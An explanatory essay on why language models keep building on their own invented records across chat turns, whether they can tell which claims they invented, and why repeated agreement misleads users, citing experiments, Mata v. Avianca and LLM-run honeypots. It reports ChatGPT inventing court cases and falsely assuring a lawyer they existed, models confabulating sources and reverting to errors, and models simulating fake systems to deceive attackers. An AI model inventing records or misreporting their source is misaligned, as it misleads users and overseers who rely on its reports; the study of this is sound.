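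In *Contextual Drag*, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of all eight open models more on MMLU-Redux, a set of general exam questions that depends heavily on knowledge, than it did on average in mathematics. Qwen3-32B fell from 71 to 41 per cent on the exam, about twice its loss in mathematics. The reliance on knowledge may explain the difference, but these were also multiple-choice questions, and a wrong option may be easier to adopt than a wrong proof.

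The mathematics results count against the simple version of the explanation. A model can recompute the answer to every one of those problems, and the Game of 24 requires only basic arithmetic. Reasoning models still did worse when shown a wrong draft, even after they had rejected it.

The running sum also differs from these tasks in how much the models relied on earlier text, and this difference probably matters more. Adding one number is easy, and the Qwen3 models' notes did not refer to their earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues told their models to examine the draft, which contained a line of reasoning to follow. Reasoning may help mainly when the model works out the answer without using the earlier text. If so, it offers little protection in a conversation about an invented server, because a question such as "Which accounts appear in that log?" sends the model back to its earlier answers.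 The model can avoid adding to the invention only if it recognises that no log was ever retrieved.

*Pigeonholing* tested models on open-ended questions from real users, where there is nothing to calculate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a thinking model, gave an average of 49 different responses in 50 attempts. When the transcript already contained five copies of one of its own responses, the average fell to 8. GPT-4.1, which does not generate working notes, went only from 48 to 46. Repeating a reasonable response is not an error, and the two models differ in many other ways, but thinking clearly did not stop Gemini's earlier text from influencing its responses.

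None of these studies tests the explanation directly. A direct test would plant either a false total or an invented log entry in a model's earlier answers, then ask a question that depends on it, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. If thinking helps because the model recomputes, it should remove most of the errors after the false total but few of those after the invented log entry.

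### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments. The newest models Fan and colleagues tested date from December 2025, and the newest in *Pigeonholing* is Claude Sonnet 4.6. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' statements against an artificial world whose facts are known, includes the more recent GPT-5.5. In the 12 hardest conditions of one part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 17.8 per cent with thinking and 19.5 per cent without, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 17.9 and 20.0 per cent.

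The lowest rate was 15.5 per cent, for o3, a model from 2025. GPT-5.5 with thinking had a rate of 17.1 per cent. The benchmark's designers selected these conditions because many models did badly in them, so the figures are a poor guide to average performance. They also don't show how often one false statement led to another. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a newer model no longer has the problem. Testing this for models released since mid-2026 will require new multi-turn experiments in which researchers plant earlier errors and then remove them.

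## Whether a model can say which of its statements it invented

A user who doubts that a server exists can ask the model whether it made the server up. A useful answer could draw on any of three abilities. The model might recognise that the claim is false when someone presents it alone in a fresh session, withdraw the claim in the original session, or accurately report where the claim came from, for example by saying that no file ever contained the server's name.

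Recognising a false claim, withdrawing it and identifying its source are separate abilities, and a model can have one and lack another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognised most of the false claims they had just used to defend a wrong answer. Recognition also depends on having information about the subject. A model has no information about a company's private servers, so in a fresh session it can only say that it has no record of one. A model can also withdraw a claim without giving its source. "Sorry, that hostname was wrong" could refer to a misread file or to a file that never existed.

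### Why the source is the hardest thing to report

When a model writes "I retrieved this from a file", it generates that sentence the same way it generated the content the sentence describes. It can do so without checking any record of how that content was produced.

Suppose a transcript contains an assistant message that names a server. In one version of events, a programmer copied the name from a real inventory and wrote the message. In the other, the model invented the name. If the two transcripts $c$ are identical, the model's report $r$ about the source has the same distribution in both:

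$$p(r \mid c, \text{copied}) = p(r \mid c, \text{invented}) = p(r \mid c).$$

Say the model answers "from an inventory" with probability $q$ and "I made it up" otherwise. If the two histories are equally likely, its chance of being right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $q$ is. The model can do better only if the histories leave different traces. A tool result in the transcript is such a trace, and when there is none, a model that checked for one could correctly report that no search took place. But the harness may have dropped the tool result to save space, and simulated output can look much like the real thing.

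All three explanations of why models build on their inventions also predict that models will make false claims about sources. Naming a file fits a transcript full of file contents. An investigator in a story would know where the evidence came from. And an answer that names a source looks more complete than one that admits there is none.

A correct report can also be right by accident. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore distinguishes accurate reports, which are true, from grounded reports, which would have been different if the facts they describe had been different. A model that calls every value "simulated" is accurate about an invented access key, but its report is not grounded, because it would give the same answer about a key that a tool had retrieved. The model that called the AI Fiesta values synthetic may have been right, but Arjun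 could not test whether its report was grounded, because he had no retrieved value to ask it about.

### ChatGPT vouches for a court case

The best-known false claim of this kind comes from the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine.

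The judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed the exchange in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on such a claim, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

One of the inventions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. Its text cited six more cases that don't exist, at least not as cited. Another invention, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers reported that they couldn't find *Zicherman*, another invented case, "which was cited by the Court in Varghese".

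Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases it had provided were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist", and that its cases were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and in the *Federal Reporter*, a published series of appeals court decisions. The appeals court's clerk confirmed that the ruling was not authentic, and the *Federal Reporter* citation belonged to a different case. Lawyers look for real decisions in those databases and the *Federal Reporter*, so naming them was a probable continuation whether or not the decision existed.

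Schwartz's firm had no account with either database, but he had searched elsewhere for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it before he submitted an excerpt to the court.

The case is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but it does little to show that the reply deceived anyone. Schwartz's screenshots are undated. His first affidavit implied that ChatGPT had reassured him before he relied on the cases. In a later declaration, he wrote that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer was worthless. Castel treated the shifting accounts as a sign of bad faith and imposed a \$5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

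### How often a model takes back a wrong answer

ChatGPT vouched for *Varghese* instead of withdrawing it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes*, measured how often models withdraw a wrong answer without being asked. They tested three small open models on two sets of questions that often lead to errors. One set asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other named a famous person's little-known parent and asked for the child.

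A model might answer the question about New York with Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia asked the model separately where Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge it needed to notice the mistake. Finally, they gave the model the question followed by the wrong answer and let it continue writing.

| Model | Birthplace: wrong answers withdrawn | Birthplace: withdrawals that were justified | Parent: wrong answers withdrawn | Parent: withdrawals that were justified |
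|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

Models seldom withdrew an answer, but the answers they withdrew were usually wrong. The low rates could be partly because a model stops before it can correct itself. Llama stopped right after its answer in 74 per cent of the birthplace examples. But Qwen almost never stopped there and still withdrew only about one wrong answer in nine.

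Yang and Jia considered two explanations. The model might register internally that its answer is false but not mention it, or it might not register this while writing. To find out which, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell right from wrong answers to unrelated quiz questions, and they call its output the model's belief. On the new questions, the probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would withdraw. The models showed the relevant knowledge when asked separately, but that knowledge apparently did not affect the probe's output while they were answering.

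When the researchers then shifted the signal towards "wrong" at the last token of the answer, the models withdrew more than 70 per cent of all answers, including correct ones. When they shifted it towards "right", the models withdrew almost none. Withdrawal therefore depends on an internal signal that can be wrong.

This experiment tested whether models of 7 or 8 billion parameters take back a statement within the same answer. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "Wait, no". They also chose only errors that the model could recognise. An invented log file isn't such an error, so the rates for invented records could well be lower.

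### What a withdrawal is worth as evidence

The high share of justified withdrawals in the table depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose that half of Llama's birthplace answers were wrong. Its figures would then mean that it withdrew 25.8 per cent of wrong answers and about 2.8 per cent of right ones. A withdrawal would be roughly nine times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. In a session where only one answer in twenty is wrong, the odds that a withdrawn answer was wrong would be

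$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{25.8}{2.8} \approx 0.48,$$

which is a probability of about 32 per cent. Two out of three withdrawals would take back something true. If the user already has good reason to suspect an invention, the same withdrawal counts for much more.

These withdrawals were also unprompted. Models give up answers, including correct ones, much more readily under pressure. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies from 2025 in which models quickly abandoned their positions and deferred to the user after repeated challenges. It reports that this happened across datasets, model families and sizes.

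A withdrawal is weaker evidence of invention if the model also withdraws true statements. In a hypothetical example, if a model withdraws 80 per cent of its inventions and 50 per cent of its true statements when a user insists that they are false, a withdrawal is only 1.6 times as likely for an invention as for a true statement. A user who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a statement was invented would raise that estimate to only about 62 per cent after the model withdrew it.

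The retraction in the AI Fiesta case is probably better evidence than one that follows an accusation, because Arjun's request for the complete files didn't suggest that they were invented. But nobody has measured how often models also retract claims about real files when they can't reproduce the files in full.

### Conversations that waver

Deng and colleagues found that conversations that began with a false answer tended to fluctuate more than those that began with a true one. They had four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer questions from six standard tests, then continued each conversation to 20 turns with stock prompts such as "Great! Continue" and "Is there any flaw in this reasoning?". The result is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if a first invention led to an increasingly consistent record, since a conversation that starts from a false answer should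 then become more settled as it goes on.

They measured the fluctuation with a small network that reads the model's internal activity and estimates how likely each answer is to be false. Write $S_k$ for its estimate at turn $k$. Their SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the series:

$$\max_k \left|\,S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}\,\right|.$$

If the estimate goes from 0.2 to 0.9 and back to 0.2, the score is 1.4. If it climbs steadily from 0.2 through 0.55 to 0.9, the score is 0, although it rises just as far. With Llama 3.1 8B, conversations that started from a false answer scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that started from a true one.

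The difference is useful but leaves many errors. When two conversations were compared, one beginning with a true answer and one with a false answer, SpikeScore gave the one that began with a false answer the higher score in about 75 to 79 per cent of pairs, averaged over the tests. Chance would give 50 per cent. Performance levelled off after 15 to 20 turns and then fell slightly, as conversations that began with a true answer also started to drift.

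The researchers also published excerpts from six conversations they chose as typical. In one, the question was how many cookies each of two guests gets if they share 14 equally. The model answered 5. Several turns later, it worked out that 14 divided by 2 is 7 and noted that its earlier reasoning conflicted with an equal share. In the next turn, it suggested that some cookies might have been saved and went back to 5.

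In another conversation, the question was about a satirical musical on L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. The model first named *The Book of Mormon*, then the correct show, and then *The Book of Mormon* again, because of its "broader recognition". Five of the six conversations follow this pattern of error, correction and return to the error.

These returns fit the view that models stay consistent with what they have already written. The correct answer appeared later in the transcript than the first answer, but the model went back to the first one and invented a reason for it. Deference to the user is a poor explanation, because in most of these cases the user had just responded to the correction with "Good" or "Perfect!"

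In the sixth conversation, the model seems to have replaced one error with another. The German question was how many of four listed animals visitors could probably see from a car on safari. The model changed its answer from three to two, counting elephants and giraffes. The researchers call this a successful correction, but elephants were not on the list.

### Does an invented server meet less resistance?

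Perhaps the model wavers on quiz questions but keeps building on an invented record because only the quiz questions have correct answers it can find. It may have learned the name of the musical in training, it can divide 14 by 2, and for some questions the passage with the answer is in its input. The correct answer competes with the false one, whereas an invented server has no correct name to compete with the one the model made up.

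This is plausible, but Deng and colleagues give no direct evidence for it. All six of their tests have known answers, and they did not compare questions a model could answer in a fresh session with questions it couldn't. Yang and Jia studied only errors the model could recognise, so they don't make this comparison either.

The prompts may also explain the difference. In all six published conversations, the correction came after the user told the model to reflect on what it had said or to analyse the matter systematically. In the five where the error returned, it did so after the user asked the model to carry on or consider other angles. Arjun mostly asked for the next detail, which is closer to a request to carry on. If he had asked the models to reflect at every other turn, their account of the server might have wavered too.

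The two findings also measure different things, since SpikeScore responds to sharp changes in the estimated truth of an answer, while a record grows when names and numbers carry over. Both can happen in one session. The invented *Varghese* decision, for example, begins with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then keeps the surname and the airline but describes an Anish Varghese who was refused a seat on an overbooked flight.

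An experimenter could separate the explanations with three sets of questions: facts the model gets right in fresh sessions, real facts it doesn't know, and details of things that don't exist. Each conversation would start from a planted false answer and continue with the same prompts. If competing knowledge causes the wavering, the wavering should be strong in the first set and weak in the other two. If the prompts cause it, the model should waver at about the same rate in all three.

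Even when a model has invented a server, it has evidence of the invention in the transcript, because no tool result there contains the server's name. Asking the model to reflect on the server's address may not bring this up. Asking where the address came from should, but the model may answer with another invention, as in *Mata v. Avianca*.

### Disowning a word

A model might also use its own internal activity to identify which statements it invented. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could report on their internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity a concept produces inside a model, added that pattern while the model was working on something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. He could check the answer because he had added the pattern himself.

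Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, even when he added it at the best place and strength. He also warns that the models often gave details about the experience that he couldn't verify and that they may have made up.

In another experiment, closer to the question of who wrote a passage, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer, then asked at the next turn whether it had meant to write that. The models usually called it an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect. The model's reply therefore depended partly on its internal activity before the word, not just on how odd the word looked in the text.

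Changing the internal state changed the answer, which is some evidence that the report was grounded in that state. But when Opus 4.1 accepted the word Lindsey had written as its own, it also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake without any such manipulation when it apologised for the Wikipedia passages that Huang and colleagues had inserted under its name.

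The ability to disown "bread" would help little with an invented hostname. "Bread" stands out because the model was unlikely to write it there, but an invented hostname usually fits its context. The model also did generate the hostname, so it could truthfully say it meant to write it. That answer wouldn't tell the user whether the model copied the name from a tool result or made it up. Copying and inventing may well produce different internal activity, but Lindsey did not test whether a model can tell them apart.

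Training may improve the reports without giving the model better access to its internal activity. In December 2025 OpenAI described training a model to write "confessions", which are reports of its own lapses. Such training can reward a true confession only if the grader can establish what happened. If the model claimed to have run a search, the grader can check the harness's log. A confession about inventing a name is harder to grade, because no log records whether the model invented the name or remembered it from its training data.

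## Why agreement across turns persuades, and what it proves

A user who can't rely on a model to say where it got a server's details might check whether the details agree. Say the model gives the same address at turn 3 and turn 9, and the log lines contain it too. Whether this confirms the address depends on how likely the same agreement would be if the model had made everything up.

### One repeated number

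Bayes's rule gives the amount by which agreement should change someone's mind:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{real record})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{invention})}.$$

The odds compare a real record with an invention, before the check (prior) and after it (posterior).

The numbers in this example are invented. A model says that a server's address is 10.20.4.173. The user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the address comes from a real record, which means odds of 1:9. The user asks again, and the second answer also ends in 173. With a real record to read from, the model would repeat the number 95 per cent of the time, allowing for an occasional misreading. If it invented a new address each time, and all 256 possible last numbers were equally likely, it would match its first answer one time in 256. The ratio is

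$$\frac{0.95}{1/256} \approx 243,$$

which moves the odds from 1:9 to about 27:1, a probability of 96 per cent.

But if the user asks both questions in the same session, the model can read its first answer in the transcript. It will then repeat an invented address as reliably as a real one, say 95 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the odds stay at 1:9 and the user has learned nothing about the server.

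More repetitions don't change the odds, because each one multiplies them by 1. A user who mistakes the repetitions for independent checks would wrongly conclude that two of them raise the odds to more than 6,500:1. The same reasoning applies to details that fit together without repeating each other. A log line with an address from the right subnet supports the record only if a model inventing the line, with the earlier answers in its context, would probably have got the subnet wrong.

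A mismatch in a fresh session is also evidence. It would occur 5 per cent of the time if the record were real and nearly always if the model were inventing independently, so it would lower the odds that the record is real from 1:9 to about 1:179.

Even fresh sessions are less independent than this calculation assumes, because the same model tends to invent the same values in all of them. A match on an unusual value is therefore much stronger evidence than a match on a default. Suppose half of the model's invented addresses end in 10, a common choice for a server, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 255 numbers. If both answers end in 10, the ratio is only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the user's 10 per cent rises to about 17 per cent. If both end in 173, the ratio is about 484.

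A fresh session also loses its value if the user's question contains the address or if account memory gives both sessions the same material. In the AI Fiesta case, Arjun's real work history was in that memory, so a second session might have produced another Zscaler hostname without any retrieval.

### Witnesses who have heard each other

Philosophers have studied this as a problem about testimony. Olsson's (2025) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, traces the modern debate to a passage that C. I. Lewis published in 1946. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence, but there are so many false stories a witness could tell that the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree unless they were telling the truth. The example above illustrates the same idea with its figure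 of 1 in 256.

Lewis also held that each witness needs at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985 and argued that agreement alone would be enough, provided the witnesses were independent. Olsson later proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. Let $A$ be the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the two reports of it. Independence here means that once we know whether $A$ is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other. Then

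$$\text{odds}(A \mid E_1, E_2) = \text{odds}(A) \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}.$$

If each witness is three times as likely to report $A$ when it is true as when it is false, two reports turn odds of 1:9 on $A$ into even odds. If each witness is equally likely to report $A$ whether it is true or false, the odds stay the same however many witnesses agree.

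Not everyone accepts that this settles the dispute. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues against reading too much into such theorems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as holding that the result depends on the probabilistic framework. But that is a dispute about witnesses who really are independent. A model that reads its earlier answers isn't, so in the formula its second answer has to be compared given the first:

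$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, A)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)} \approx 1.$$

Thirty consistent turns therefore count as roughly one independent source. ChatGPT's assurance that the *Varghese* case existed was not independent confirmation either, because the invented case was already in the conversation.

No general rule lets a reader judge how likely the record is to be true from its coherence alone, without considering where it came from. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in 2003 with two sets of three statements, supposing that independent and equally reliable sources had reported every statement. Which set was more likely to be true depended on how reliable the sources were. A measure of coherence that depends only on the statements ranks the two sets the same way however reliable the sources are, so it must sometimes be wrong. Olsson reached a similar result by a different proof.

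Added detail can make a story both more coherent and less probable, as Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out in 1994. Olsson's encyclopedia entry illustrates this with an example. One person says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly, and the two statements fit together poorly. When a third person says that Tweety is a penguin, everything fits, but the three statements together can't be more likely to be true than the first two.

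Bovens and Olsson replied that the comparison doesn't count the third report as evidence. If an independent person says that Tweety is a penguin, this can make the whole account more believable. The reply is sound for three people, but it doesn't apply when a model explains a gap in its invented server logs with an invented maintenance window. The reader then has one more statement that could be false and no new source.

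### Asking again in fresh sessions

Some methods for detecting hallucination automate the kind of comparison Shanahan and colleagues propose, in which widely differing answers to the same question suggest an invention. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) did this in *SelfCheckGPT* with short biographies GPT-3 had written. They sampled 20 more answers to the same request and scored each sentence of the original by how well the new answers supported it.

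Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, first group the answers by meaning, so that "It is in Frankfurt" and "Frankfurt hosts it" count as the same answer. If a share $p(m)$ of the answers has meaning $m$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_m p(m) \ln p(m).$$

If ten answers all place a server in Frankfurt, their entropy is 0. If eight are Frankfurt and two are Dublin, it is about 0.5. If all ten are different cities, it is about 2.3, which strongly suggests that the model is guessing.

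In a long session, both methods have the same weakness as that comparison. Once an invented Frankfurt server is in the transcript, new attempts will repeat it, so the entropy will be close to 0. An investigator therefore has to ask the question in fresh sessions, with everything that came from the model removed. This may leave nothing to ask when the question is one like "Which accounts appear in that log?" The investigator can instead test the first invention, since the rest of the record depends on it.

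Farquhar and colleagues aim their method at arbitrary errors and say that it won't catch systematic ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in Fermi estimation, which involves making rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average answer to each question, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. But the average could be far off, and in that case more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

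### Whether a second model is a second witness

Several recent studies find that models share many of their mistakes, so a different company's model may give the same wrong answer despite its different training. If the two models made unrelated mistakes, this would rarely happen, and their agreement would be stronger evidence that the answer is right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on two large sets of benchmark results. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one set and 60 per cent in the other, about double the rate expected by chance or more. Some pairs are obviously connected, such as two versions of Llama where one builds on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and neither company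 has announced a link between the models. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so choosing two accurate models doesn't prevent shared errors.

With a few assumptions, we can use these figures in the odds calculation. Suppose the second model confirms a right answer 80 per cent of the time. When the first model is wrong, suppose the second is also wrong half the time and gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, so it confirms a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. Confirmation is then 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely when the first answer is right as when it is wrong. This raises a 10 per cent chance that the answer is right to about 23 per cent, a much smaller increase than most people would expect.

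Adding more models may not help much either. In the Fermi study, two models' average errors on the same question correlated at 0.83 across 105 pairs of models. Quantities of extreme size inflate this figure, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gives 0.60 to 0.69 for measures less sensitive to them. If the errors were independent, averaging 15 models would reduce them by a factor of about 3.9, but in one comparison the factor was 1.00, meaning no reduction. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, but removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

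*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. It describes the three models as one oracle with noise. That probably overstates the case. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would make identical errors without sharing any knowledge, because their answers are scored against the same outcomes. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

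Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because one wrong option may tempt almost everyone. When comparing two models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the remaining models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer is. The correction makes sense for a researcher testing whether the two models are unusually alike, but it doesn't help a user check whether an answer is true, because a second model will confirm a wrong answer that every model tends to choose.

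None of these studies asked models to invent a private server. With thousands of possible names, two models should rarely invent the same unusual one, so a match on "fra-pay-db-03" from two separate sessions would deserve attention, but both could easily invent a generic name like "db-prod-01". And if the user pastes one model's answer into a question to another, as happened with the nouns in Arjun's questions, the second answer is not independent of the first.

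### What makes the record convincing

Trusting a consistent record often works, because someone who invents a story has to remember it, and false stories tend to develop gaps under questioning. Detail is also laborious for a person to fake. When only someone with access to a system could easily write ten pages of matching logs, the logs were good evidence of access. A model avoids both difficulties because it can reread its story at every turn and write the logs in seconds.

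Added detail can make a story more convincing even as it makes the story less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Some judged that event alone, and others judged a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, much as a failed login supplies a reason for an invented incident report.

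Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect with text from language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The participants judged single answers to test questions, so the study didn't measure what happens as detail accumulates over twenty turns.

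The order of the evidence also affects how persuasive it is. Pennington and Hastie proposed that jurors decide a case by arranging the evidence into a story. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), they gave mock jurors the same murder evidence in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78 per cent chose a guilty verdict. When the arrangement was reversed, 31 per cent did. A chat about an invented breach tends to follow story order, because the user keeps asking what lies behind the previous answer. The model will also write the timeline on request, so the reader doesn't have to assemble it.

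Pennington and Hastie's evidence came from a trial, so applying it to chat transcripts is an extrapolation. The closest test with model output is probably *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). It found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on the wrong answers. Readers therefore treat contradictions as a warning, and a model that reads its own transcript tends to produce fewer of them.

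Repetition alone can make a statement more believable. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their belief in repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false. One common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) found a small effect of this kind just by printing statements in colours that were easier to read. Both experiments used short factual statements written by people. A hostname that appears in every answer for an hour should become familiar in the same way, but the experiments don't show how much that would strengthen the belief of a security engineer who is actively checking it.

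Invented logs also look like program output, which readers have good reason to trust. The "200 OK" in the AI Fiesta output would normally be evidence that a request had succeeded, but in simulated output it is just another likely token. Tests with simulated computers come closest to measuring the effect of this format, but they haven't compared the same invention in terminal format and in ordinary prose.

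True personal facts can lend credibility to false claims beside them. The best evidence comes from a phishing experiment. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues emailed students at Indiana University a link to a page that asked for their university password. When the email seemed to come from a friend, whose name the researchers had taken from public profiles, 72 per cent entered a valid password. When it seemed to come from a stranger at the university, 16 per cent did. The friendship was real, but it was no evidence that the link was safe. The real work history beside Arjun's invented hostname could have a similar effect, though the experiment involved trust in a friend, and facts about oneself may be less persuasive.

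### Tests with decoy computers

A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers and is meant to pass for a real computer, so that defenders can watch them or waste their time. Because a language model can play a Linux terminal, as Degrave showed, researchers have built honeypots in which a model writes every response.

*LLM in the Shell* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2023) describes a honeypot called shelLM, which ran on GPT-3.5. As in a chat service, the model receives the whole transcript again with every command. The software also saves the transcript and supplies it when the same attacker reconnects, so a file created one day is still there the next. The designers give the model its own inventions to read so that later ones will agree with them, relying on the same process that misleads chat users.

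They asked 12 participants to use the system and say, for each response, whether it helped to reveal a honeypot. Everyone knew from the start that it was one. Three Linux experts then judged the same responses. Across 226 commands, the results were:

| | Experts: matches a real shell | Experts: doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Participants: matches a real shell | 167 | 1 |
| Participants: doesn't match | 17 | 41 |

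Participants accepted 168 of the 226 responses, or 74 per cent. Sladić and colleagues say responses looked right 90 per cent of the time, but they count only the 184 responses that the experts considered realistic, of which participants accepted 167. Participants also caught 41 of the 42 responses that the experts considered wrong, so under these conditions people were very good at noticing a bad response. But a response can match a real shell perfectly and still describe files that don't exist, and the test could not detect this.

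A larger study tested whether people can tell that the whole system is fake, which is the more important question for an invented record. In *VelLMes*, Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 89 people from a university computer security class to either a real machine running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, or shelLM, now using a GPT-3.5 model further trained for the role. Participants had to steal a secret key without being detected and then say what they had been using. They knew in advance that it might be a honeypot, but not that a language model might be running it.

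| System | Judged real | Judged a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Real Ubuntu machine (46 people) | 16 (34.8%) | 30 (65.2%) |
| Model-run shell (43 people) | 13 (30.2%) | 30 (69.8%) |

The paper's main claim is that the model deceived about 30 per cent of the people who used it, but only 35 per cent of those who used the real machine believed it was real. A participant's verdict of "real" was therefore 34.8/30.2, or about 1.15, times as likely for a real computer as for an invented one, which made it almost worthless as evidence. Overall, 46 of the 89 participants were right, about what random guessing would achieve. With groups this small, the true difference between the systems could be considerably larger, or zero.

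Sladić and colleagues think that the warning and the classroom setting made participants too suspicious. They guess that without this bias nearly half would have called their system, shelLM, real, and more would have said so of the real Ubuntu machine. Some participants rejected the Ubuntu machine because it had many files with enticing names or because the task was too easy. Those who rejected shelLM mentioned commands that worked only sometimes or gave partial output. Some who thought shelLM was real said they had tried many commands and noticed nothing strange. The odds calculation shows why this reasoning is unreliable when one model writes all the responses.

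The same paper gives some evidence that the shared history makes a simulation more convincing. The researchers ran automatic tests both in one continuous session and with a separate session for each test. GPT-4 passed all 12 shell tests in the continuous session and 10 in separate ones. For a simulated web server, it passed 9 of 10 tests in the continuous session and 4 in separate ones. But the specially trained model did slightly better in separate sessions, and the results for a simulated mail server didn't change. The tests checked for expected content as well as consistency, so they don't isolate the effect of agreement between answers.

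When the researchers put ten copies of shelLM on the internet for five days in February 2025, about 99 per cent of its responses to automated attacks were correct. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because a script doesn't form an opinion about the machine. Only one session came from a person, who typed seven commands and got six correct responses.

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of this research, regard this as a general weakness. Studies mostly record unsophisticated automated traffic or test small groups of people, and they doubt that a simulation alone can convince a skilled human for long. *LLMHoney* (2025), a laboratory test of 13 model configurations, found hallucination rates of 15.8 to 25.9 per cent in smaller models, high enough that a sophisticated attacker would probably notice.

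Someone testing a honeypot has an advantage over a chat user because they expect a trick and can run a command whose correct output they know. Someone who asks a chat assistant about an unfamiliar company's network has no known output to compare with the answer. The models in these experiments are also several years old, so newer ones may well make fewer of the mistakes that revealed shelLM as a honeypot.

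### False reports in the field

Invented security incidents have already taken up people's time outside the laboratory. CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, an opinion piece by two consultants at FTI Consulting, describes a company that faced a news story about a data breach that never happened. A language model had supplied the technical details. A reporter asked for comment, and within hours the company was drafting statements. The consultants don't name the company, and they work in crisis communications and data science for a firm that advises on such problems. CyberScoop says it confirmed the incident with them, which is weaker than an independent check.

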